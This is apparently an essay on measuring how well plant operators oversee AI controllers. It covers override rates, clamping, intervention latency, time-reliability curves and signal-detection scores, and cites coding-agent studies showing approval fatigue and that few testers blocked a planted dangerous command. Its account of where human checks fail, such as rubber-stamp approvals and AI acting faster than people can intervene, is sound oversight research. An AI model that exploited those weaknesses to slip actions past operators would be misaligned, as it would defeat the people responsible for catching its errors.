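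The conventional controller most similar to an AI agent is model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of the process to coordinate many variables at once, usually by changing the set points of PID controllers. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites average time in service of 86% in a Shell survey of advanced controllers and 77% in a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon. Individual controllers can fall far below these averages. A monthly report in Oil & Gas Journal's *Ethylene plant uses best practices to improve controller performance* shows one controller in service for about 12% of a 30-day month. It ran all day on two days and for about a third of the day on five others, probably during the day shift while engineers were present. A breakdown by shift would be more useful than the average, because running only when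 engineers are present is a different problem from failing at random.

Time in service also misses controllers that are on but can't do anything. Desborough and Miller report that as many as 30% of MPC controllers were inoperative, and that operators had made a similar number useless by tightening the limits within which the controllers could act. In *Switching off*, a consultant's account of why operators turn these systems off, Boder describes an oil refinery where this happened gradually. Operators clamped most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, until the optimiser above several controllers had no freedom left. Somebody then switched it off, and it stayed off for quite a while. Boder calls clamping the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

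Operators can also override an AI agent by clamping it, which a count of rejected proposals would miss. Suppose an operator narrows the AI's permitted steam range from 17–22 tonnes an hour to 19.9–20.1. The AI stays in service but has almost nothing left to propose, so the crew has very little to reject, and both the service factor and the override rate look healthy. The plant therefore has to log changes to the AI's limits as well. Boder mentions a stricter remedy, used at few sites, of locking most of the limits. Operators who dislike what the controller does must then switch it off, and engineers can see that and have to deal with the cause. However, good operators lose a useful way to adjust the controller.

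The remaining traditional measure is the number of operator interventions per shift. Control Station's *When Operators Become the Controller* (2026) defines these as switches between manual and automatic, set-point changes in automatic, and changes to a controller's output in manual. Desborough and Miller say operators make hundreds per shift. At 200 a shift, operators of the gas-treatment unit would make 12,000 interventions in a month, of which only 20 would be overrides of the AI. The plant could not distinguish those overrides from the other interventions unless it linked each one to a proposal.

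Reducing interventions is a poor target for an AI that operators are supposed to check, because interventions also fall when operators stop checking. Control Station, which sells monitoring software, treats a fall in interventions as a key measure of success. That is reasonable for a badly tuned PID controller, where the operator's repeated corrections are a symptom of the fault.

The same target already appears in plans for AI. Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, describe how they would evaluate an assistant for operators of a particle detector at CERN. They would log every manual command, match it against the AI's recommendations, and aim for fewer manual interventions per shift over time. Matching commands to recommendations would provide the data needed to count overrides. They would also measure the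 AI's accuracy by having operators label each suggestion correct, partially correct or incorrect.

If operators at the gas-treatment unit used that accuracy measure, labelling every proposal they rejected as incorrect and every other one as correct, crews A and B would both report that the AI was 98% accurate. That figure is right, but 15 of the 20 proposals that crew B labelled incorrect were fine, and retraining the AI on those labels would make it worse.

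### Why operators switch controllers off

Engineering papers on model predictive control (MPC) give many reasons why operators switch it off. Sometimes the controller has become worse and operators are right to reject it. The trade magazine Control describes an MPC application at the Mandan refinery in North Dakota that started up in 2001 and ran for about a year. Changes to the distillation section then made its models inaccurate, and the operators turned most of it off. This seems to be common. According to a separate article in Control, companies that don't regularly maintain the models behind their advanced controllers turn off about 65% of such projects in the second and third years.

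Other switch-offs are false rejections. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues warn in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that operators may turn the controller off whenever they don't understand what it is doing, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Their example is a paper machine where two steam pressures control moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moisture readings off target, and one steam pressure reaches its limit. The MPC controller then deliberately lets the other pressure's moisture reading fall below target, because this brings the first reading closer to its own target. This looks like an overreaction to an operator used to controllers that each manage one reading. The AI at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery moves 13 valves, so its actions may be even harder to understand than those of this two-input system.

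Forbes and colleagues also describe the opposite reaction, in which operators may hand over all responsibility to the controller and blame it for every problem. Both reactions come from not understanding the controller, but this one lowers the override rate while the first raises it. A plant with both kinds of operator could therefore have an ordinary average override rate.

Operators sometimes override a controller for reasons that have little to do with its decisions. Boder has seen operators switch off a system because they missed the training or preferred to run the unit themselves. They also tend to switch off a whole large controller when only one part of it has a problem. Desborough and Miller describe a typical case in which a night-shift operator retunes a controller and doesn't tell the day shift. The next operator gets a stream of alarms from it and puts it in manual. A review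 would find that the day-shift operator acted sensibly. Retraining that person or replacing the algorithm wouldn't fix the problem, because the fault was in the handover.

Controllers also stay off after the problem that led someone to switch them off has passed. *Why Some APC Applications Lose Performance Over Time*, by Moreira, Neumann and Oliveira, draws on experience at the Brazilian chemical company Braskem. It lists, among the causes of lost performance, operators' reluctance to turn a controller back on when they don't know why someone turned it off. The hours out of service can therefore reflect poor note-keeping more than how many people distrusted the controller. A plant can separate the two by asking operators for a reason when they switch the AI off and showing that reason to the next shift.

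The list has no frequencies, and neither Boder nor Forbes and colleagues say how much each cause contributes. Their papers do establish that a low service factor isn't evidence of bad operators or a bad controller until someone has investigated why it is low.

### Approvals and interruptions of a coding agent

Much larger datasets on how people oversee AI agents come from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users of Claude Code supervise it as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. The paper also measured interruptions per turn, where a turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent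 in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in around 9%.

As users gained experience, they approved actions less often and interrupted more. Anthropic attributes this to a change in method. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In control-room terms, they moved from advice towards autonomous control. Either figure alone would be misleading, because the drop in approvals could suggest that experienced users had stopped supervising, and the rise in interruptions that they had become more vigilant. A plant that moves its AI from advice to autonomous control should expect the same shift in its own figures, so its override rates before and after the move aren't comparable.

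Counting the interruptions overstates how often users overrode the agent, because many interruptions had other causes. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%), because they had received enough help (7%), or because they wanted to take the next step themselves (7%).

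Anthropic also reports that its own staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence than Aramco's report of fewer interventions at Fadhili, because Anthropic also measured results. It isn't independent evidence, though, since Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

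There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to a control room. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before releasing it. Without a good simulator, an operator can't test a steam cut before making it. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some of the change with experience may just be people adjusting their settings. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users who reach 750 sessions probably liked the tool from the start, so the figures may partly reflect differences between people rather than changes in their behavior.

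In Anthropic's later figures, users were approving 97% of permission requests by August 2026, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call the likely cause "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. But the high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because attentive users would also approve safe, routine commands, which Anthropic acknowledges probably make up most of the requests.

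In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The override rate would not have shown this, because one dangerous command among dozens of safe ones barely affects it.

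The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage than an engineer or an operator who works near the column would. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. Still, 13.6% is low enough that a plant which relies on operators to approve a long series of routine proposals has reason to take its own measurement.

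### Were the overrides right?

The operator's reason in the earlier log entry, "Analyser looks stuck, 02:30 lab sample was 3.8", is a good one because an engineer can check it. A menu with entries such as "not appropriate now" is quicker to fill in but much less useful, since a busy operator will pick any entry to close the window. Even an honest reason only records what the operator believed, so someone else has to judge whether the belief was correct.

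Hospitals have measured overrides of drug alerts. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that the dose is wrong for someone with weak kidneys, and the doctor can override the warning. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers overrode about 53% of more than 157,000 such alerts. Reviewers judged that, on average, about half of the overrides they assessed were appropriate.

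Prescribers overrode 78% of the kidney-related alerts and 77% of the allergy alerts. Reviewers considered only 12% of the kidney-related overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. These real data show the same pattern as crews A and B, with nearly identical override rates but opposite conclusions about whether people should have overridden.

The percentages won't transfer to a plant. A doctor who overrides a drug alert carries on with something they had already decided to do, whereas an operator who overrides an AI proposal stops a change that the AI suggested. Many drug alerts are also irrelevant to the patient, so high override rates can be partly justified. But the method of reviewing whether overrides were justified transfers well, and it takes little work because the gas-treatment unit has only 20 overrides a month. Reviewers would find 18 of the 20 justified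 under crew A, and only 5 under crew B.

Reviewers can find most overrides justified even when operators miss most of the AI's errors. Suppose the AI made 100 wrong proposals in a month, and a crew stopped 18 of them and rejected 2 correct ones. Reviewers would find 90% of the overrides justified, although 82 errors went through. To find such errors, the plant has to mix some accepted proposals in with the overrides it sends to reviewers.

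## Intervention latency

Operators can override the AI correctly and still act too slowly to prevent harm, as in the accident at the air separation plant. Intervention latency is the time from the start of an anomaly, or from its first visible sign, to the operator's first effective action. These two starting points can give very different numbers for the same event, so anyone reporting a latency has to state which one they used.

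### From fault to recovery

Suppose the AI controls the steam in the gas-treatment unit directly and cuts it too far at 14:00. The solution takes a while to circulate, so the hydrogen sulphide reading doesn't start to rise until 14:06. An engineer later works out that the operator had until 14:16 to act before bad gas would reach the pipeline.

| Step | Time | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|
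| Anomaly starts | 14:00 | Log of the AI's actions, once someone knows which one was wrong |
| First visible sign | 14:06 | Process data and a record of what the screen displayed |
| Operator notices | 14:08 | Eye tracker, or a guess from mouse clicks |
| Operator diagnoses the cause | 14:11 | Simulator session with questions, or an interview |
| First effective action: steam raised | 14:12 | Control system log |
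| Last needed action: AI suspended | 14:14 | Control system log, after a review of which actions mattered |
| Process recovers | 14:25 | Process data |

The latency is 12 minutes from the start of the anomaly, or 6 from the first visible sign. Available time, which ends when action can no longer prevent harm, is 16 minutes from the start, or 10 from the first sign. The operator therefore had 4 minutes to spare, or only 2 if the AI would have cut the steam again unless the operator suspended it. Subtracting the 6-minute latency from the 16 minutes available would wrongly give 10 minutes, because the two are measured from different points.

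The 14:16 deadline already allows for the column's slow recovery. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a 2022 method for estimating how often nuclear operators fail, instead includes the recovery in the time operators need, because starting to cool a reactor takes far less time than getting it cool. It then compares the total with a later deadline. Either approach works if the recovery is counted exactly once.

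The two middle steps in the table are hard to measure. Plants often use the time when an operator acknowledges an alarm as a proxy for when they noticed the problem, since it is easy to get from alarm logs. In an engineering thesis, Hills analysed the times between an alarm's appearance, its acknowledgement and the return to normal, and found that alarms that repeat very often corrupt the measurements until someone repairs or removes them. Acknowledging an alarm also silences the horn, so an operator may do it quickly just to stop the noise. Eye tracking gives better evidence that the operator looked at the right trend, but people can look at a trend without taking it in. In a simulator, such as the one in the formaldehyde-plant study described later, researchers choose when the fault starts and can ask the operator what is happening.

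With logs alone, a plant can usually measure the time between the first visible sign of a problem and the operator's first action. It cannot tell whether a slow operator was slow to notice the problem or slow to diagnose it, and these need different remedies. A clearer alarm helps operators notice a problem but does little for someone who is already watching the right trend and doesn't understand it.

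### The AI's share of the delay

When the AI detects the anomaly or proposes the correction, part of the delay comes from the AI. In the log entry for the stuck analyser, the operator took 2 minutes 35 seconds to reject the proposal. To measure the AI's part of the delay, the plant also needs to log when the data arrived and when the calculation finished.

An AI's schedule can add more delay than its computing time. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that can act every five minutes on a simulated grid of 118 substations, and a prototype that offers the agent's suggestions to operators in real time. On a five-minute schedule, if a line overloads just after one cycle, the agent cannot respond for almost five minutes, even if it needs only a second to compute a solution.

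Adding the two delays together can hide an increase in one of them. Suppose an upgrade to the gas unit's AI cuts the AI's delay from 3 minutes to 30 seconds, but operators, who now handle the unit less, take 4 minutes to respond instead of 2. The total falls from 5 minutes to 4.5 even though operators respond more slowly. Plant staff will discover the slowdown when the AI fails to flag an anomaly.

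### Fast compared with what?

A response time can only be judged against the time the operator had to respond. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, gives an example of storage spheres where operators have more than 60 minutes after a low-level alarm to switch to another tank. A four-minute response would be excellent there but too late for a compressor that overheats in three minutes.

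Process engineers call the available time the process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it like this:

process safety time = (value at which harm occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change

In one of Akintoye and Harrow's scenarios, coolant stops flowing to a condenser and the gas leaving a compressor heats up from its normal 62°C. The alarm sounds at 80°C and the equipment's limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose by a steady 10°C a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have four minutes to respond after the alarm. Real processes rarely change at a steady rate, so Akintoye and Harrow check each estimate by simulating the plant. Their equation measures the available time from the alarm, whereas the safety standard they quote, IEC 61511, measures it from the failure. Latency has the same ambiguity, and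 anyone who uses one starting point for latency and the other for available time will get the margin wrong.

Longer latencies can also be deliberate. NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices*, a 2006 review, mentions reactor crews who must start a backup shutdown system before a pool of water reaches 43°C. Some crews start it as soon as they can, while others wait until just before the limit. Both succeed, and the crews that wait may have good reasons. A target for average latency would penalise the crews that wait, even though they act within the limit.

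The share of the available time that the operator used is therefore the more useful number. In the steam example, this was 6 minutes out of 10, or 60%, measured from the first visible sign. When operators must take several actions in sequence, a delay in the first also leaves less time for the next. In its 2022 method, the NRC tells analysts to account for this.

### What the alarm standards expect

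Most guidance on operator response time concerns alarms. The main documents are ISA-18.2 (from the US-based automation society), its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191 (a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment). ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 treat time as a property of each alarm. The 2022 edition of IEC 62682 includes an "allowable response time" and a "consequence threshold" in its alarm timeline. Allowable response time runs from the alarm to the last moment the operator can still avoid the consequence, so each plant has to work it out from its own process.

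Rules of thumb disagree on how much time operators should have to respond to alarms that a plant counts as a safety layer. Akintoye and Harrow cite a minimum of about 20 to 30 minutes from the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, which has since been updated, most recently with a fourth edition in November 2024. The safety consultancy exida, in *Saved by the Bell* (2009), assumes that operators succeed 90% of the time only if they have more than 20 minutes, are trained and monitor the process constantly. Bridges accepts much shorter times, requiring more than 5 minutes if the operator can deal with the problem from the control room and more than 10 if someone has to go out into the plant. He adds that the time allowed for the response should be at most half the process safety time.

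The gas-treatment unit fails all of these tests. Ten minutes from the first sign is half the minimum that was set in EEMUA 191, and half of those ten minutes is five, just short of Bridges' "more than 5". The plant should therefore not rely on the operator alone to keep bad gas out of the pipeline. Akintoye and Harrow reached the same conclusion about all three scenarios they simulated for a chemical plant, where the available time was well below 20 minutes.

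These figures are mostly engineering judgement. ISA (2016) notes that engineers can calculate the reliability of a safety system but can only estimate human performance, and asks whether a designer could be confident that an operator would fail just once in 100 alarms. HSE, the British regulator, is also cautious. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* puts an alarm in a more demanding class when the claimed risk reduction exceeds a factor of ten, and then treats the operator's response as part of a safety instrumented system.

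Bridges wants plants to replace judgement with data from drills. Operators should practise until they fail to respond in time less than one time in ten, which may take one drill per operator per alarm each year. Even this gives limited proof, because operators who fail 14% of the time would still get through 20 drills without a failure about one time in twenty.

The guidance also assumes that the operator isn't overloaded with alarms. EEMUA 191, as quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, sets a limit of one alarm every ten minutes on average in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. A definition reproduced by IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Investigators at an Esso plant counted 8,500 alarms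 in a 12-hour shift, or about one every five seconds. A slow response under those conditions is much stronger evidence about the alarm system than about the operator.

AI adds two complications. First, all of these clocks start with an alarm, and a wrong AI action may not set one off. The stuck analyser would not have triggered one, because its reading stayed normal. Second, Bridges applies a rule to conventional plants that if an operator's mistake starts an event, the safety analysis can't count on the same operator to stop it, since whatever caused the mistake is probably still there. By that logic, an operator who has just approved a wrong proposal shouldn't also count as the safeguard against its effects.

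### The time-reliability curve

Nuclear safety analysts have a formula that combines response time with available time. It gives the probability that the crew has made no effective response by time t:

P(no effective response by t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m)/σ)

Here m is the median response time, and σ describes how widely the times spread. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The formula assumes that the logarithms of the response times are normally distributed, so the times themselves cluster around the median, with a long tail of slow responses.

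This example uses invented values for the gas-treatment unit: a median response time of 4 minutes, σ of 0.6, and 10 minutes available from the first visible sign. The ratio t/m is 2.5, its natural logarithm is 0.916, and dividing by 0.6 gives 1.53. Φ(1.53) is about 0.94, so operators fail to respond in time in about 6% of cases. If the median rises to 6 minutes, the same steps give a failure rate of about 20%, roughly three times as high, even though the median is still well below the 10 minutes available.

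The formula comes from HCR/ORE, a method published by EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, and based on experiments with crews in nuclear simulators. In the original version, t covers only the time for diagnosis, so analysts subtract the time needed to carry out the action. If the action takes 2 of the 10 minutes, the 4-minute median gives a failure rate of 12% instead of 6%. Analysts then add the chance that the crew carries out the action wrongly.

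The result depends heavily on σ. In its 2022 method, the NRC suggests 0.28 for actions inside a nuclear control room when analysts have only a single estimate of the response time. With that value, the 6% falls to 0.05% because the tail is shorter. The slowest one in twenty responses take at least 1.6 times the median, compared with at least 2.7 times when σ is 0.6. The 0.28 comes from crews responding to nuclear events. I don't expect it to hold for someone trying to work out why an AI has moved a valve, but only measurements at the plant could settle that.

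NRC's 2006 review lists several weaknesses in the method:

- The experimental data are proprietary, so outsiders could not check whether the curve fits. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has since compared four types of distribution on completion times from the EPRI experiments and found that this one fitted best, which answers part of the objection.
- The curve can be far too optimistic when there is plenty of time. With a 4-minute median, σ of 0.6 and an hour available, it predicts about three failures in a million, which nobody should believe of a human being.
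- Analysts often have only a few simulator runs, or ask operators how long they would take, and operators seldom have a good sense of this.
- The method assumes that the crew will reach the right diagnosis if it has long enough.

The last weakness matters most for AI oversight. More time doesn't help an operator who believes the stuck analyser. NRC's 2022 method therefore estimates the probability of running out of time separately from the probability of misjudging the situation with enough time, then combines them. If operators misjudge the situation in 10% of cases and run out of time in 6%, they fail in 1 − 0.90 × 0.94, or about 15%. With unlimited time, they would still fail in 10%.

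### Missing responses and slow ones

Some operators never respond, and these cases are often missing from the data because there is no response time to record. Suppose a plant runs the steam fault ten times in a simulator, with 10 minutes to respond in each run. Seven operators respond, after 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 minutes. Two do not respond within the 10 minutes. The simulator crashes 5.5 minutes into the remaining run.

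Averaging only the recorded times gives a mean of 3.9 minutes and no failures, since every recorded response came in time. The three other runs are censored, meaning that the response time is unknown but longer than the period of observation. The usual way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier method, which tracks the share of operators who have not yet responded. At each successive response, the method multiplies that share by the fraction of operators still under observation who do not respond at that time. After the response at 5 minutes, the share is 40%. The crash then removes one operator and leaves three, one of whom responds at 6 minutes. The share falls to 40% × 2/3, or 27%, which is the estimated failure rate.

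The method only works if the reason for the cut-off is unrelated to how slow the operator was. This is true of a simulator crash but usually not of a real trip, because trips often occur when nobody has intervened. If the trip marks the end of the available time, the case is a failure to respond in time.

Even with complete data, the mean is the wrong number to watch, because harm comes from the slow responses. Here are two invented shifts with 10 minutes available:

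| | Day shift | Night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Median response | 4.5 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
| σ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Mean response | 4.7 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Slowest tenth take longer than | 6.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| No response within 10 minutes | 0.4% | 6% |

The shifts' mean response times are almost equal and the night shift has the shorter median, but the night shift fails about sixteen times as often. Among the response-time summaries in the table, only the figure for the slowest tenth gives a clear warning of this. NRC describes a similar pattern in real crews, where most finish close to the median but a few take much longer, for reasons that depend on the scenario and go beyond differences in training.

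The drawback is that with only ten runs, the slowest tenth is a single run. A plant needs dozens of events before this figure means much, and until then it makes sense to look into each slow response individually. Control charts, covered later, help to tell whether a change in the figure is more than chance.

### Approvals that are too fast

When the AI proposes a change and waits for an answer, a very short response time can be a warning sign. Suppose a proposal in the gas unit comes with 60 words of explanation and a two-hour trend. At four words a second, the text alone takes 15 seconds to read, so an operator who accepts after 3 seconds has not read it all.

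Where the AI only advises, the plant could count how many recommendations operators accept in less than the minimum time needed to read them. This measure doesn't apply under veto or autonomous control, because the AI doesn't need an operator's acceptance to act.

A fast response may also reflect expertise. An experienced operator may have been watching the steam trend for ten minutes and already know what the proposal should be, so a glance at the number is enough. Bridges wants the response to a critical alarm to become "second nature", because there is often no time to look up a procedure. It would be odd to train people for speed and then treat speed as misconduct. But experience shouldn't automatically be assumed to explain a fast response. The original nuclear formula adjusted the median response time for operator experience, but NRC reports that EPRI dropped the adjustment because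 simulator experiments did not support it.

A better test is whether the operator slows down when a proposal is wrong. If one operator takes a median of 4 seconds over correct proposals and 40 over wrong ones, the fast approvals look like expertise. If another takes 4 seconds over both, the response times give no evidence that anyone checked. With only 20 wrong proposals a month shared among four crews, collecting enough data for this comparison takes a long time. Some errors also look normal even to a careful operator, and some delays have unrelated causes, such as a phone call.

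Greying out the accept button for 15 seconds would remove fast approvals from the log without showing that operators had read anything. The plant would also lose a warning sign that operators may be approving recommendations without reading them.

### Taking over after a long watch

People who have been watching a process tend to take longer to step in than people who have been running it, partly because, as Bainbridge argued, they lack a feel for what it is doing. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat situation awareness as a condition for a safe handover from AI to human. Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of the current state of the process and where it is heading.

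In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, an early form of AI, and then made the system fail. Poorer situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People lost less awareness when they kept more control over the task, and the researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from active to passive processing of information. Because a navigation task is very different from running a gas plant, the result supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

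The size of any delay caused by passive watching matters because the time-reliability curve is steep. If an hour of passive watching raised the median response in the gas unit from 4 minutes to 6, failures would rise from 6% to 20%. A plant with a simulator could measure the delay directly by giving operators the same fault after an hour of manual control and after an hour of watching the AI. It should also record how long each operator had gone without operating the unit before a real anomaly. Latencies measured in drills that everybody expects will probably be too short, because the operators are already alert.

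### When the AI is faster than the operator

An AI that acts in seconds can use up the time available to intervene before the operator notices anything. In the steam example, an AI that adjusted the set point every 30 seconds would have made 24 more changes by the time the operator acted at 14:12. Nobody could review those changes one at a time, so the only practical intervention left would be to stop the AI.

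*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review on critical infrastructure by Australia's national science agency, lists "machine-speed decision-making" among the ways people lose the ability to intervene in time. It proposes that operating companies judge an AI system partly by its detection-to-containment latency. This measure starts at detection, so it would miss the minutes before anyone noticed a problem, which may be most of the delay in a control room. The review summarises existing literature and does not measure how quickly operators respond. Gaube and colleagues go further and accept that human oversight may not be possible in some settings. They warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

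Training operators to react faster will not close a gap between seconds and minutes. Thapa and colleagues suggest restricting what the AI may do, monitoring it automatically and giving it a safe fallback state. A process plant could, for example, limit how quickly the AI can move a set point. If this halved the rate at which the gas went bad, the operator would have 20 minutes after the first sign instead of 10, and with a median response time of 4 minutes the failure rate would drop from 6% to 0.4%. But a slower drift is also harder to spot. If the median response time doubled to 8 minutes, the failure rate would return to 6%, so the plant would have to test the limit with its operators before relying on it.

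## Scoring over-reliance and under-reliance

Neither an override count nor a response time shows whether operators rely on the AI too much or too little, because that depends on whether the AI was right. Once a reviewer has settled this, every proposal falls into one of four groups:

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance |
| Operator rejects | Under-reliance | Caught error |

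Under autonomous control, "follows" means that the operator leaves the AI's action in place.

Crews A and B, which both overrode 2.0% of the AI's proposals, get very different scores:

| Score | Calculation | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Wrong proposals followed ÷ all wrong proposals | 2 of 20, or 10% | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Under-reliance | Correct proposals rejected ÷ all correct proposals | 2 of 980, or 0.2% | 15 of 980, or 1.5% |
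| Share of overrides that were right | Wrong proposals rejected ÷ all overrides | 18 of 20, or 90% | 5 of 20, or 25% |

The over-reliance score is 100% minus the catch rate, and the under-reliance score is the false-rejection rate under another name.

The share of overrides that were right is the easiest score to get, but it depends on the AI's error rate. Suppose the AI improves until only 1 proposal in 1,000 is wrong, while crew A's judgment stays the same. Per 1,000 proposals, the crew would on average catch 0.9 errors and reject 2 correct proposals, so only 31% of its overrides would be right. A manager might wrongly conclude that the crew had become unreasonable.

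The over-reliance and under-reliance scores don't have this problem, but a plant needs both, because a crew that accepts everything has no under-reliance.

### Ability and readiness to override

A crew can miss errors because it can't recognise them or because it is reluctant to object. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate these causes. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the theory's two quantities, sensitivity (how well someone can tell a signal from noise) and the response criterion (how much evidence they want before they respond). Here the signal is a wrong proposal and the response is an override.

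Imagine that every proposal strikes the operator as more or less suspicious. Wrong proposals look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The operator overrides any proposal that looks suspicious enough. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, shows where the operator draws the line. It is zero halfway between the two averages, and higher values mean more reluctance to override. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas:

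d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

The function z is the inverse of Φ in the time-reliability curve, so it turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For crew A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.002) is about −2.87, so d′ is about 4.2 and c is 0.8. For crew B, the corresponding values are −0.67 and −2.16, so d′ is about 1.5 and c is 1.4.

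Crew B is therefore more reluctant to override than crew A, but its main problem is that it struggles to tell good proposals from bad ones. If a manager urged crew B to be more suspicious until it caught 90% of errors, and its d′ stayed the same, it would also reject about 42% of correct proposals, or about 410 a month. The plant would do better to give the crew more information or training. A third crew might have crew A's d′ of 4.2 but object so rarely that it caught only half the errors and almost never rejected a correct proposal. A high d′ alone therefore doesn't make a plant safe, though encouraging this crew to object more often might be enough to help it.

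How ready should operators be to override? The same paper gives the threshold that produces the best results on average, which can be put like this:

best threshold = (share of proposals that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of rejecting a right one ÷ cost of following a wrong one)

The threshold is a likelihood ratio. At a threshold of 5, for example, operators should override only when what they see is at least five times as likely with a wrong proposal as with a right one. In the gas-treatment unit, the first ratio, of right to wrong proposals, is 980 to 20, or 49. If following a wrong proposal is 49 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the threshold is 1. At that threshold, crew B would catch about 15 of the 20 errors and reject about 220 correct proposals, which the stakes would justify.

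By this standard, over-reliance means overriding too rarely for the stakes. An acceptance rate that is sensible for small steam savings could be far too high for proposals that might let hydrogen sulphide through. The formula also implies that operators should demand more evidence before overriding a more accurate AI, so some of the fall in catch rate after an upgrade may be reasonable.

Sensitivity is hard to calculate when errors are rare. A crew that catches all 20 errors has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the errors caught and one to the total, which gives 20.5 ÷ 21, or 97.6%. The same correction applies to false rejections. It would lower crew A's d′ from 4.2 to 4.0.

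A single d′ also combines errors that people could have noticed with undetectable ones. If an AI's mistakes follow no pattern that a person can detect, even the most attentive crew will have a d′ of zero for them.

Managers who find d′ hard to explain could use a simpler measure. Lee proposes tracking how strongly people's acceptance depends on whether the AI is correct. The simplest way is to subtract the acceptance rate for wrong proposals from the rate for correct ones. Crew A accepts 99.8% of correct proposals and 10% of wrong ones, a gap of about 90 percentage points, compared with 23 for crew B.

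Changes to the screen can raise acceptance without improving judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate responses by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. It warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. A plant that measured only the overall share of appropriate responses after adding explanations could draw that conclusion by mistake.

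### Acting on warnings and trusting silence

The four groups cover only the AI's proposals. An AI can also fail by staying silent when something is wrong, and operators may respond differently to its silence than to its advice. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when a system gives a warning, from reliance, which in this narrower sense is staying passive when it gives none.

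Suppose the AI in the gas-treatment unit also warns operators of anomalies. An operator who investigates every warning but never checks the trends in between shows a lot of both. If the AI treats the stuck analyser's readings as valid and gives no warning, investigating every warning won't help the operator catch the fault.

Scores built on proposals and overrides miss operators' passivity almost entirely, because the log records when operators respond to warnings but not when they are passive. A plant could get some idea of passivity by recording how often operators open trends or ask for laboratory samples during quiet periods, and comparing this with the months before the AI was installed.

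Some passivity is sensible. In the signal detection model of responsibility, people apply different criteria after an alarm and after no alarm, because the chance of a real problem differs. Suppose an anomaly occurs in 2% of hours, and the AI warns in 90% of those hours and in 5% of the rest. Before the operator looks at the AI, the odds against an anomaly are 49 to 1. They fall to less than 3 to 1 after a warning and rise to about 465 to 1 if there is none. The operator is right to check much less when the AI is silent, but not to stop altogether, because the AI would miss an average of two anomalies every 1,000 hours.

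It makes sense to score compliance and reliance separately because, in principle, false alarms should weaken compliance and missed anomalies should weaken reliance. In practice, frequent false alarms can weaken both, perhaps because people notice a false alarm more easily than a miss.

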